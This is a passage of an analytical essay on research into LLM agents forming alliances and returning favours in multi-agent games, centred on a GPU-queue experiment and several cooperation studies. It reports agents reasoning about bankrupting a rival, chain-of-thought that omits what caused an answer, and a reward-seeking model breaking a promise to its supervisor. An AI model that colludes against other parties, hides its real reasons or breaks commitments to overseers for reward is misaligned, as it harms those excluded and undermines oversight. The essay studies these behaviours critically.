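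The published rules point to the stricter reading, because the GPU runs stages in queue order and an agent whose stage doesn't fit has to wait. But in the appendix, C expects to get past. C wrote that after it moved A to the front, B would go bankrupt and drop out, "leaving a clear path for me to complete my own Phase 2".

In the version with the fee, the reported result contradicts C's expectation. A finished its job, C completed only stage one, and the remaining order was B and then C. Huang and colleagues explain that another guarantee would have cost A money without benefiting it. That explanation makes sense only if C needed the guarantee. If C could have gone past B, it would have had the time and money to finish.

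C therefore probably could not pass B, and its reasoning contained a mistake. This is not certain, because some things in the logs, including a "Priority GPU" and a deadline for stage one, are absent from the published rules. The agents may have seen differently worded rules, perhaps with something about bankrupt agents.

### What calculating agents would do

Backward induction starts at hour 16, when A has finished and C is stuck behind B. In the first case, a guarantee costs $80. A gains nothing by moving C forward, so it keeps its money.

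At hour 12, C has just completed stage one and can see what A will do later. If C pays $80 to move A forward, A finishes and C doesn't. If C pays nothing, B takes the next six hours and C still doesn't finish, so C is better off keeping the $80. If B had run second, it would have faced the same choice and made the same decision.

At hour 6, A can work out that neither B nor C will help it. Paying $80 to put C ahead of B would be a waste, so A doesn't do it. The agents follow the plain queue, no agent uses a guarantee, and none finishes. Yet both A and C would gain from carrying out the whole plan if they valued a finished job at more than $280. The plan would cost A $280, made up of two guarantees at $80 each and $120 of computing. It would cost C $200, because C would pay for only one guarantee.

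If guarantees are free, A has no reason at hour 16 to help C or to refuse, so either choice is rational. C therefore loses nothing by helping A at hour 12. If it didn't help, B would take six of the eight remaining cheap hours and C would certainly fail, whereas helping gives C at least a chance. So C would return the favour even if it had no sense of gratitude.

In the free version, A has no reason to prefer one partner to the other. If A had done nothing at hour 6, B would have run second and would then have had the same reason to help A as C does. Calculation can explain why C helps A in this version, but not why A helps C first.

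The difference between the partners matters if A expects a favour to make its recipient more helpful. B already has the next place, so at hour 6 A can do a favour only for C.

The answers change if C can get past a stuck B. Whoever runs second then has a good reason to spend $80 on A's behalf, since moving A forward keeps the third agent from starting and leaves the second agent exactly four hours for its own stage two. A would therefore pay nothing, let B run next and wait for B's help, and the order would be A, B, A, B.

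With the fee, fully calculating agents form no alliance if the queue is strict, and A allies with B if it isn't. Neither version of the rule leads to an alliance between A and C.

### What happened

When guarantees were free, A and C tended to form an alliance, and the stages ran in the order A, C, A, C. Both agents finished within their budgets. B ran nothing and still had its original $180.

This fits the free solution, but so would several other outcomes, so the fit is weak evidence that the agents calculated. If the queue was strict, A must have moved C forward after finishing its own job, when C could do nothing more for it. But A lost nothing through the guarantee, and Huang and colleagues publish no reasoning from that moment.

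These language-model agents exchanged free favours without contracts or messages, whereas the reinforcement learners of Hughes and colleagues needed contracts to start exchanging gifts.

With the $80 fee, the order was A, C, A. A paid to move C ahead of B, and C paid to move A ahead of B. A then finished and did not pay again to return C's favour, so C was left behind B with four cheap hours that neither of them could use.

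Backward induction predicts A's final decision but not the two payments before it. C's job would have gone unfinished either way, but C ended up with $420 instead of the $500 it would have had if it had refused to help.

C's payment may still have been reasonable if it was unsure what A would do. Suppose finishing is worth $400 to C after computing costs. A guarantee for A is then worth paying $80 for if C thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance that A will return the favour. Alternatively, C may have made the mistake in its log of thinking it could get past B. In that case, it was buying its own success and didn't expect to need A again.

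A's payment is harder to explain by calculation. A could have let B run next at no cost and hoped for B's help. If finishing is worth $400 to A as well, paying $80 for C makes sense only if C is at least 20 percentage points more likely than B to help A. Either A was counting on C to reciprocate, or it failed to consider what B might do. A then declined to reciprocate when its own turn came.

Huang and colleagues attribute the shorter alliance to the fee, which is plausible, since the agents' jobs, budgets and prices were otherwise the same. But they don't report how many trials followed each pattern at each fee.

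### The reasons the agents wrote down

The appendix prints three excerpts from A's reasoning and one from C's. In the first, A describes its guarantee as "Creating an ally". It also correctly identifies the central insight of the game, which is that eight cheap hours will remain after C's first stage, enough for both A and C to finish if B stays out.

A then got the order wrong, planning for C to run stage two in hours 13 to 16 and for itself to follow in hours 17 to 20. Under the published rules, C can't run two stages in a row, because it goes to the back after stage one and cannot guarantee itself. The alliance worked because C moved A forward first.

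In another excerpt, A expected the same profit whether it let B go next or promoted C. It chose C because "This introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". It added that delaying B's $500 might be useful in the long term and would show that A was willing to change the course of the game. The same guarantee thus appears as the start of a partnership in one log and as an attempt to disrupt a rival in another.

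Under the stated objective, A's payoff depends on whether A finishes and how much it spends, so disrupting B or making it poorer helps A only if that frees cheap hours for A. The agents nevertheless wrote about one another as competitors to weaken or remove. Some of that could come from the prompt, but Huang and colleagues do not print its wording for this experiment.

The third excerpt shows why A never guaranteed B. B was already next, so with a guarantee "nothing changes". This is right, so A's record of always choosing C is not evidence that it preferred C as a partner. In one version, guaranteeing B would also have cost $80.

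In its reasoning, C considered a guarantee for B but rejected it as a "shortsighted betrayal" of A, which had helped C earlier. C also worried that B would become a powerful competitor. It preferred to help A: "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." Huang and colleagues describe this as gratitude, but the excerpt is mostly about strategy. C called helping A the strategically sound decision and explained how it would bankrupt B.

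At this point, C would act the same way whether it was reciprocating or pursuing its own interest, so the log isn't enough to distinguish the two motives, even if C's stated reasons are its real ones.

C also overlooked the queue order, which A had noticed. B was at the front after C's first stage, so a guarantee for B would again have changed nothing. C was therefore choosing between helping A and letting the queue continue, though it described the choice as one between two allies.

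### Six trials, and some unclear counts

The main counts come from six trials. A used a guarantee after its first stage in four of them and never chose B. Huang and colleagues report that C, after receiving a guarantee from A, guaranteed A in four of the six trials and B in two.

These numbers are inconsistent as written, because if A helped C in only four trials, C cannot have responded to A's help in six. C may have returned the favour in all four of those trials and guaranteed B in the two in which A had done nothing. The project page, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and Wang, 2025), reports that coalitions formed in four of six trials, which gives some support to this reading.

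The figures for C may instead come from a different set of six trials, in all of which A had helped C. C would then have repaid two thirds of the favours it received. The appendix has detailed records of individual trials for several other experiments but none for the queue, so readers cannot check this.

The guarantees for B had no effect under either reading. If A had helped C first, B was already at the front when C completed its stage. If A had not, C completed its stage at hour 18, when nobody could use the two cheap hours that remained. These two trials therefore should not be counted as cases in which C formed an alliance with B.

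On the first reading, B must have run second and then declined to help A in the two trials without a guarantee from A, since C could not otherwise have completed a stage. C, in the same position but after receiving a favour, would have helped A four times out of four. If four helpful choices and two unhelpful ones fell at random among the six trials, this exact division would occur one time in 15. That would hint at direct reciprocity, but it depends on a guess about what the counts mean.

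A better test would use B as a comparison. Experimenters could force A to do nothing at hour 6 in half of the trials and to help C in the other half. At hour 12, the agent that ran second would face the same payoffs in both halves, but only C would have received a favour. If C helped A more often than B did, the favour would be the likely reason. Huang and colleagues omit this comparison, the most useful one in the game, because they report nothing about B's choices.

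Every trial also started with the queue in the order A, B, C, so each name always had the same starting position. Shuffling the names would be an easy way to check whether the letters made a difference.

Even if the counts were clear, six trials would be too few to estimate well how often such alliances form. The standard 95% interval for a result of four out of six runs from about 22% to 96%. If the six trials were divided between the two fees, each fee had even fewer. The experiment does show that an A–C alliance can form without anyone telling the agents to make one, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that.

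Huang and colleagues also do not name the model that played the queue game. Their project page lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the whole study but does not link any of them to this experiment. The choice could matter a great deal. In the same paper's warehouse experiment, where an agent could avoid a penalty for idleness by doing a colleague's work, Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did.

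All four models date from 2024 or 2025. A more capable model might spot C's mistake about the queue, or anticipate that A will stop paying once it has finished. It could then be less willing to join the alliance when guarantees cost money, so better models would not necessarily cooperate more in this game.

### Was the alliance a failure?

Huang and colleagues call the A–C alliance a "monopolization failure". A trial counts as one if some of the agents, but not all, use up the entire cheap period and at least one agent cannot complete its job within its budget. The next table applies this definition to the plain queue and the two reported patterns.

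| Order of stages | Cheap hours used | Jobs finished | Money left (A, B, C) | Counts as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (no guarantees) | 18 | 0 | $500, $500, $500 | No |
| A, C, A, C (free guarantees) | 20 | 2 | $380, $180, $380 | Yes |
| A, C, A ($80 guarantees) | 16 | 1 | $300, $180, $420 | No |

Only the pattern that finishes the most jobs counts as a failure. The plain queue finishes no jobs, but it passes because all three agents share the cheap hours and two of those hours go unused.

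The alliance still causes B a real loss. B would have completed stage one in the plain queue and ended up with $500, but under the alliance it ends up with $180 and no work done. B cannot prevent this because it never completes a stage, so it never gets to use a guarantee.

The alliance's effect on the group as a whole depends on the value of a finished job. The three agents have $1,500 between them after the plain queue and $940 after the free alliance. The $560 difference is B's missing $500 bonus plus $60 of extra computing. The alliance is worth this cost if each of the two finished jobs is worth more than $280. The experiment doesn't set a value for a finished job, so it can't show that the alliance made the group worse off.

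Three jobs need 30 cheap hours, but only 20 exist, and no agent can afford stage two at the higher price. At least one agent has to go without a finished job under any schedule, so A and C did not hoard a resource that could have served everyone. B could reasonably object to how the others chose the loser, but the plain queue, which treats all three agents equally, leaves none of them with a finished job.

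The definition of monopolization failure is most misleading with the $80 fee. Huang and colleagues report fewer such failures with the fee, and the order A, C, A is not counted as one because four cheap hours go unused. But B is as badly off as in the free alliance, and C loses the job it would have finished. The fee would help B only if it deterred A from making the first guarantee or C from returning it, but in the pattern they describe, both agents paid.

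## Three explanations of why agents ally

C may have moved A to the front of the queue because it worked out that this was best for its own job, because it had picked up a habit of returning favours in training, or because it reacted to something in the wording of the prompt. All three explanations fit the move at hour 12, but they predict different behaviour if the payoffs or the wording change.

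### Calculation

One explanation is that agents act out of calculated self-interest. They help each other when the rules make helping benefit them and stop when it no longer does. Tewolde and colleagues make the best case for this. They report that their agents justified most decisions at least partly by self-interest. In the three-player version of the shared pot, self-interest appeared in the reasoning around 90% of the time. Conformity to social norms and dislike of inequality hardly ever appeared in any game. The researchers conclude that modern models understand that "cooperation can be the best choice" even for an agent with selfish goals.

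Huang and colleagues take a similar view of their wider set of experiments. They report that warnings against collusion or instructions to behave fairly often did not stop agents from exploiting others while doing so was still advantageous and no rule prevented it. Agents that mainly followed the wording of their prompts should have responded to such warnings.

Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximize its own points, which weakens the evidence from stated reasons. An agent that writes about maximizing its points may only be repeating its instructions.

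In the queue, calculation explains why C helped A when guarantees were free and why A refused to pay for C once its own job was done. A also sounds like it is weighing costs and benefits when it remarks that promoting C would unsettle its competitors "at no cost to me". The two $80 payments are harder to explain this way.

### Learned norms

Language models learn from text written by people, and in much of that text friends return favours and partners share their gains. Developers then train the models further to be helpful. Either stage of training could make an agent inclined to be fair, whether or not fairness benefits it in the game it is playing.

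Yao and colleagues write that "fairness reasoning is central" to the cooperation they observed. They describe an agent's goal as its own payoff plus a share of the other agents' payoffs, minus a penalty for bidding far from the others' bids. An agent with this goal would give up some profit to keep the outcome even. O'Neill and colleagues point to a tension between a model's training as a "helpful assistant" and its role as a "competitive player". They add that models inherit human biases and mental shortcuts.

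Zhang and colleagues, however, describe research in which models showed strong hostility to out-groups in the context of US politics, much as people do. An agent could therefore learn from the same training text both to stand by its partner and to shut out a third player.

The main difficulty for this explanation is that, in Yao and colleagues' own equations, the weight an agent puts on the others' payoffs shrinks as the last round approaches and drops to almost nothing after an opponent bids too high. An agent that valued fairness for its own sake would have no reason to care less about it in round nine than in round two. The fairness the agents describe may partly be an investment in future cooperation.

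A norm of repayment is the simplest explanation for C's $80 payment to A in the queue. C had received a costly favour, returned it, and rejected the alternative as a "betrayal". The norm doesn't explain A's first guarantee, since nobody had yet helped A. A also broke the norm by leaving C stuck at the end.

### Cues in the prompt

An agent might also respond to the words, examples and format of its prompt without working through the payoffs or holding any general commitment to fairness. For example, it might help a "teammate" simply because that is what teammates usually do in text. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) says that models rely on "semantic and heuristic reasoning rather than explicit incentive optimization", meaning that they react to what the words suggest and apply rules of thumb. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites earlier research in which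 changing the story around a game greatly changed a model's strategy, although the payoffs stayed the same.

A's reasoning in the queue gives this some support. A described the guarantee as a "use it or lose it" tool and called letting B go next "the default, passive option". It admitted that promoting C was a gamble but preferred it to doing nothing. These reasons concern how the rules present the choice more than what A would gain. If the rules had made C next by default and required an action to let B go, A might have left C in place for the opposite reason.

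The word "guarantee" may also encourage agents to ally, because it suggests a partnership. Huang and colleagues took the idea from credit, where one person vouches for another. In a separate experiment on dividing up tasks, they gave the agents an energetic, self-confident and reward-seeking persona. If the unpublished queue prompt contained anything similar, it could explain some of the talk about weakening competitors.

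*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns about a comparable problem in research on whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. It compares this research to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it. An experimenter who writes a prompt about allies and rivals could likewise be prompting agents to form alliances without realizing it.

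Cues can explain almost any result after the fact, because every prompt contains some words that could have caused it. The explanation is useful only when researchers specify in advance which words should matter. It also can't account for differences between models without the other two explanations. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* mentions research that found persistent "strategic fingerprints", or styles of play particular to each model.

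### Where the explanations disagree

The table gives the predictions of each explanation in its pure form.

| | Calculation | Learned norms | Cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment on the last move | None if it costs anything; either choice if it is free | Agents repay, even at some cost | Depends on whether the prompt presents the favour as a debt |
| Response to a fee | Help stops once the fee exceeds the expected return | Help falls gradually, and agents still repay costly favours | The name of the fee matters more than its size |
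| Choice of partner | Whoever most improves the agent's own prospects | Whoever helped before or treated others well | Whoever the prompt describes as a friend or makes the obvious choice |
| Loyalty when only one can win | Ends when betrayal improves the chance of winning | Lasts longer than it pays | Depends on whether the prompt stresses winning or partnership |
| New wording, same payoffs | No change | Some change, if the words bring a different norm to mind | Large change |
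| More capable model | Closer to the best move, whether that is helping or refusing | Little change, unless training also changed the norms | Less distraction by irrelevant words, but perhaps more attention to hints about what the experimenter wants |

All three explanations could easily apply to the same agent. A model may have learned a norm of sharing that it applies only when the prompt mentions a team, and it may abandon that norm when sharing means giving up too much. People do this too. A useful experiment would measure how much each factor changes behaviour by varying either the payoffs or the wording while keeping the other fixed.

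Huang and colleagues tried only fees of $0 and $80. Suppose they had also charged A $1 for its last guarantee, when C was stuck and could do nothing more for A. An agent that cared only about its own job and money would refuse to pay either $1 or $80. An agent with a norm of repayment would probably pay $1, even if it found $80 too much. A's refusal to pay $80 therefore rules out only a strong norm of repayment.

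### Whether written reasoning reveals the motive

It would be easier to ask the agents for their reasons, or to read the reasoning they write before they act. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Several recent studies have tested how often it is faithful.

A common method is to plant a hint that points to an answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) did this with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, then examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of those cases and the most faithful in 89.9%. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

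These results matter most for the explanation based on cues. If a hint can change an answer without appearing in the reasoning, then a word like "teammates" can change an agent's choice of ally in the same way. Agents in these games rarely write that they helped another agent because of how the prompt described it, but one would expect this even if the description had caused the help.

Where a model gives its reasons also affects how much it discloses. Young's keyword search found that about 87.5% of the private reasoning acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. The short rationale that accompanies each move in O'Neill and colleagues' territory game may resemble a final answer more than private reasoning, which would make it weaker evidence. Young also notes that three methods of classifying the same reasoning gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points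 apart. Tewolde and colleagues' figures for their agents' justifications come from a single judge, GPT-5.2, so they are best read as approximate.

Models can also write convincing reasons for a choice that something else caused. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment that reordered the answer options to make one more attractive. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option and argued for it in detail, even when it was wrong, but never mentioned the order. Those models are old, but newer ones have related problems. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models departed from a source document. In its reasoning, Claude usually argued that the source was misinformation, whereas GPT-4o typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. Two agents that desert an ally could differ in the same way, with one giving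 a respectable reason and the other giving none.

Some reasoning has little effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from models' reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, it changed less than 18% of the time. The reasoning as a whole may still have been useful, because the remaining sentences could have contained the same information. For the reasoning model R1, removing a sentence from a solution to a maths problem changed the answer more than 90% of the time.

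The difference depends partly on whether an agent needs written reasoning to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model could not do the task without it. An agent probably has to write out some steps to work out who can finish in 20 cheap hours, but it can name a friend to save from a vote without any. The queue logs may therefore be decent evidence of how the agents thought the schedule worked, but they are worse evidence of why A cared about disrupting B, or whether C would have helped A without expecting anything in return.

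### Inside a repeated prisoner's dilemma

The most relevant study, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), looks at what happens inside a model as it plays. A fairly small reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, played 250 games against five simple programs. A player scored 5 for grabbing while the other held back, 3 if both held back, 1 if both grabbed, and 0 for holding back while the other grabbed. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70%.

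After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers had it name the program it thought it was facing and the move it would make. Its belief about the opponent generally settled before its choice of move, and changes in the belief helped predict later changes in the choice. This supports the idea that the model was calculating and that its reasoning contributed to the result.

The model's treatment of an opponent that always cooperated fits the same explanation. Its average probability of grabbing rose from 0.60 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the last ten. A strong norm of returning kindness should have lowered that probability.

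But calculating did not make the model play well. Against tit for tat, always holding back is worth 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points, while always grabbing is worth 5 + 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 7.3. The model's probability of making the better choice was 0.71 before it began to reason and 0.35 afterwards. As rounds of mutual grabbing built up, it increasingly mistook its tit-for-tat partner for a program that always grabs. An observer who saw only the moves might have taken this error for selfishness.

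Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that estimates which words a model's internal activity is leading towards. In one round, it detected words about exploitation 605 tokens (short pieces of text) before the written reasoning first mentioned exploitation. Across the games, most of the concepts they detected never appeared in the text, and they call the written reasoning a "partial account". But they did not suppress the concepts to see whether the moves changed, so fear of exploitation may have accompanied the decision without causing it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) describes a more direct approach, altering a model's internal beliefs and observing what happens in the game.

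### Changing the payoffs

When two motives lead to the same action, telling them apart requires a situation in which they lead to different actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to models that may have learned to please the automatic grader that scores them in training. A model that has learned this behaves just like one that follows its developers' wishes, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

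The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing a task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a late training version of OpenAI's o3, the copy whose documents described a grader that rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

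Someone who tested only the second copy of the late version would have concluded that the model had a strong norm of keeping promises. The model's reasoning often made its choice explicit, so it is worth reading, but comparing the two copies was necessary to show how much the promise-keeping depended on the expected reward. These versions had received no safety training and were not bargaining with other agents, so the results are weak evidence of how often a released model would betray an ally.

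*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a simpler test. Researchers change the factor that the model's reasoning presents as decisive and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The queue experiment includes a rough version of this test. One reason A gave for promoting C was that it cost nothing, yet in the pattern that Huang and colleagues report for the $80 fee, A still promoted C. The lack of a cost was therefore probably not essential, although A may have had a different reason in those trials.

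Identifying C's motive would require two altered versions of the game. In one, the cheap period could last only 16 hours. If C cannot get past B in the queue, it has no chance of finishing, but it can still return A's favour by letting A use the last four hours. In the other, the period could remain at 20 hours and the software, instead of A, could move C forward at hour 6. C would then owe A nothing, but helping A would still be its only chance to finish. In both versions, C's guarantee could cost $1 and A's could stay free, so a calculating C would have a reason to refuse whenever helping brought it nothing.

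C would help only in the 20-hour version if it calculates, and only in the 16-hour version if it simply repays favours. If C helped in both or in neither, the next step would be to rename the guarantee and run both versions again.

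## Do agents return favours when nothing more is to be gained?

In the queue with $80 guarantees, A refused to pay for C once C could do nothing more for it, but this was one refusal at one price. Larger experiments remove the future benefit of helping by having agents play a game only once, making another round unlikely, or announcing the last round in advance. In all of these cases, an agent that helps only for future gain should stop helping, while one with a norm of repayment should still help a partner that has just helped it, at least when it gives up little by doing so.

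### Games played once

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the shared server (3, 2, 1 and 0).
- In the public goods game, each of three players kept one point or put it into a pot, which grew by half and was then split equally.
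- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differed, the cheaper seller earned the lower price plus 2 and the other earned the lower price minus 2, so each wanted to undercut the other slightly.
- In the trust game, one player chose whether to invest with another, who chose whether to share the proceeds.

When the agents played only once, the newer models almost always made the selfish choice. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though only about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

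These results are good evidence against general kindness in agents told to maximize their own points, but weaker evidence about repayment, because most one-shot games contain no favour to repay. The trust game comes closest. In the story behind it, the investor has already entrusted the other player with $1 and is deciding whether to add $4. But the prompt lists only the moves and payoffs, and the second player has to choose before learning what the investor did, so it can't know that it has a favour to return.

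### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms to the games. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again. Under reputation, each agent got a new partner every round and saw that partner's record. A fuller version of reputation also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.

Under mediation, the agents proposed mediators, voted on them, and decided whether to let the winning mediator move for them. A mediator knows how many players have delegated and makes the same move for all who have. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator holds back if both players delegate and grabs if only one does. If B delegates to such a mediator, A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone.

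Contracts were payments between players that depended on their moves. Suppose a player who grabs must pay 2 to a player who holds back. If the other player holds back, grabbing now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while holding back earns 2. If the other player grabs, grabbing earns 1, while holding back now earns 2. Each player therefore does better by holding back, whatever the other does.

The table converts average payoffs to a scale from 0 (everyone was selfish) to 100 (everyone cooperated). In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each cooperative move adds the same amount to the group's total, so the score is also the percentage of moves that were cooperative (with early rounds counting more in the repeated games).

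| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, simple | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | not tested |
| Reputation, fuller | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

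In the trust column, the 89 for repetition means that investors invested 89% of the time. It doesn't measure how often the second player repaid them, because an investment raises the two players' combined payoff from 8 to 20 whether or not the second player shares.

Selection is simulated with a population that starts with equal shares of the six models and shifts over 1,000 steps towards those that score best. The models themselves don't change. With no mechanism, selection removes the generous models and cooperation falls from 7 to 2. With repetition, it rises from 59 to 99, because models that cooperate with each other earn more than those that don't. A population of agents can therefore become more cooperative under pressure to earn more, as long as the rules reward cooperation.

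Agents did much worse when their partners changed. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational agents could sustain full cooperation under all four mechanisms, but the average score fell from 59 with a fixed partner to 32 with changing partners, and to 23 when agents were also given information about their partners' partners.

Neither calculation nor a norm of repaying kindness explains the behaviour under reputation very well. Agents punished defectors by defecting against them 80–100% of the time, but they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple reputation, cooperation rose from 32% to 54% when the chance of another round fell from 90% to 70%, even though a calculating agent has less reason to protect its reputation when the game is likely to end sooner. With a fixed partner, the same change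 made almost no difference (84% and 86%). This is compatible with calculation, because both chances of another round are well above the threshold of one half.

Mediation and contracts worked better because they reward cooperation immediately. The agents mostly designed them well. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as not cooperating, whatever the others did. Claude was sometimes too generous, though. It averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had cooperated, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's average varied widely between repeats, so a few bad deals may explain its low score.

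### When another round is unlikely

Repeated games provide a stronger test when the match is likely to end too soon for helping to be worthwhile. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which language-model agents played against one another and against fixed programs such as tit for tat. Types of player that scored well had more copies in the next phase. The prompt included the goal of maximizing total score and the chance that the match would end after each round.

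The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the threshold is again a one-half chance of another round. Of the three conditions below, two have a higher chance than that and one has a lower chance. The figures are the percentages of moves that were cooperative.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as a calculating player should. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, and it never defected first in the tournament with the shortest games. No GPT-4o mini players were left by its third phase, while the number of Gemini players grew from two of the 24 to 16.

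GPT-4o mini's apparently strong norm of cooperation may have been a miscalculation. In one explanation, it cited the 75% chance that the game would end but still chose to cooperate because "this could foster trust" in later rounds. If that was its real reason, it cooperated to benefit from rounds that would probably never happen, so its choice would not show a willingness to give something up. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and these models are now old.

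Newer models also cooperate readily when a game has more rounds to come. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), models wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Strategies written under neutral instructions cooperated with one another 100% of the time for Claude 4.6, 99.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 88% for GPT-5.4 Mini. When the instructions asked for an aggressive strategy, cooperation with the neutral strategies fell to 29%, 63% and 2% respectively. The attitude requested in a prompt can therefore affect cooperation more than the choice of model, so a high rate under one prompt doesn't establish that a model has a stable norm of cooperation.

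An earlier experiment came close to testing generosity in a last round. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each agent 10 units and paired them at random. One agent in each pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount given. Agents swapped between giving and receiving from round to round, and the higher-scoring half survived into the next generation.

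An agent that receives in the last round has an advantage because it never has to give again. Vallinder and Hughes made the scores fairer by running the game twice per generation, so that each agent ended once as a recipient. The donor in a last round can earn nothing back, but the recipient is usually not the agent that helped the donor earlier, so a final gift in this game would be a sign of generosity more than of repayment.

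### Two sellers near the end of a game

Yao and colleagues measured how much weight an agent gives to another's profit as the rounds run out. They used two games. One was the bidding game. If the capacity is C and all the bids add up to X, an agent that bids x has a payoff of

U(Cx/X) − x,

where U is the value it places on its share. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximize their total profit, without further advice, changed their moves very slowly. The runs where agents cut their bids together and reached the best joint outcome used the prompt that recommended this plan, so they are evidence that agents can carry it out, not that they would come up with it.

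In the other game, Cournot competition, two sellers each choose a quantity to sell. If one sells x and the other y, the first earns x(15 − x − y). In equilibrium, both sell 5 and earn 25. If both hold back to 3.75, each earns about 28.1. But a seller whose rival holds back can sell 5.625 and earn about 31.6, leaving the rival with about 21.1. Holding back is therefore a favour, because the seller gives up profit it could have earned by selling more.

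In Yao and colleagues' equation for an agent's goal, θ is the weight on the other seller's profit. If the penalty for choosing a different quantity from the other seller is zero, the best choice satisfies

15 − 2x − y − θy = 0, so θ = (15 − 2x − y)/y.

An agent with θ = 0 cares only about its own profit, and one with θ = 1 cares equally about its own profit and the other agent's. In the main example, both sellers began with a quantity of 5. One then cut its quantity to 4, which gives θ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. The other seller also cut its quantity, and by round five both were at 3.75, which gives θ = 1.

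The experimenters then made the first seller break the arrangement by selling 5.625. The second seller responded by selling 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have maximized its profit, so it gave up a little profit to punish the first. When the experimenters had the first seller cut its quantity to 2.5, the second went back to 3.75.

After several rounds of mutual restraint, the agents stopped cooperating near the end. In round nine, one agent increased its quantity to 4.5, for a θ of 0.6. In the final round, an agent sold 5.25, the most profitable response to a rival selling 4.5, so its θ was 0, meaning it gave its partner's profit no weight.

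The result for the final move is more convincing than the general model. In Yao and colleagues' model, θ can't exceed the fraction of rounds remaining. In a ten-round game, the limit is 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine, but the fitted values were 1 and 0.6. The agents apparently kept cooperating for longer than the model allows and then stopped more suddenly. Each move also provides only one equation for two unknowns, θ and the size of the penalty, so the researchers have to assume one to calculate the other. They tested mainly one language model, Gemini Pro, and did only a few runs.

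### When everyone knows which round is last

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on last rounds, from tests of 25 models on 38 games. In the ten-round cooperation games, the prompt stated the total number of rounds and labelled the moves with neutral letters. People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length.

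Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through round nine, then dropped to 0% in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to 0%. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates in that round, at 56% and 59%. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

The two Gemini models returned no favours on the last move, whatever their opponents had done. This matches the final move in the Cournot game, where the model also came from the Gemini Pro line. It also fits the theory that selfish players build a reputation and then exploit it.

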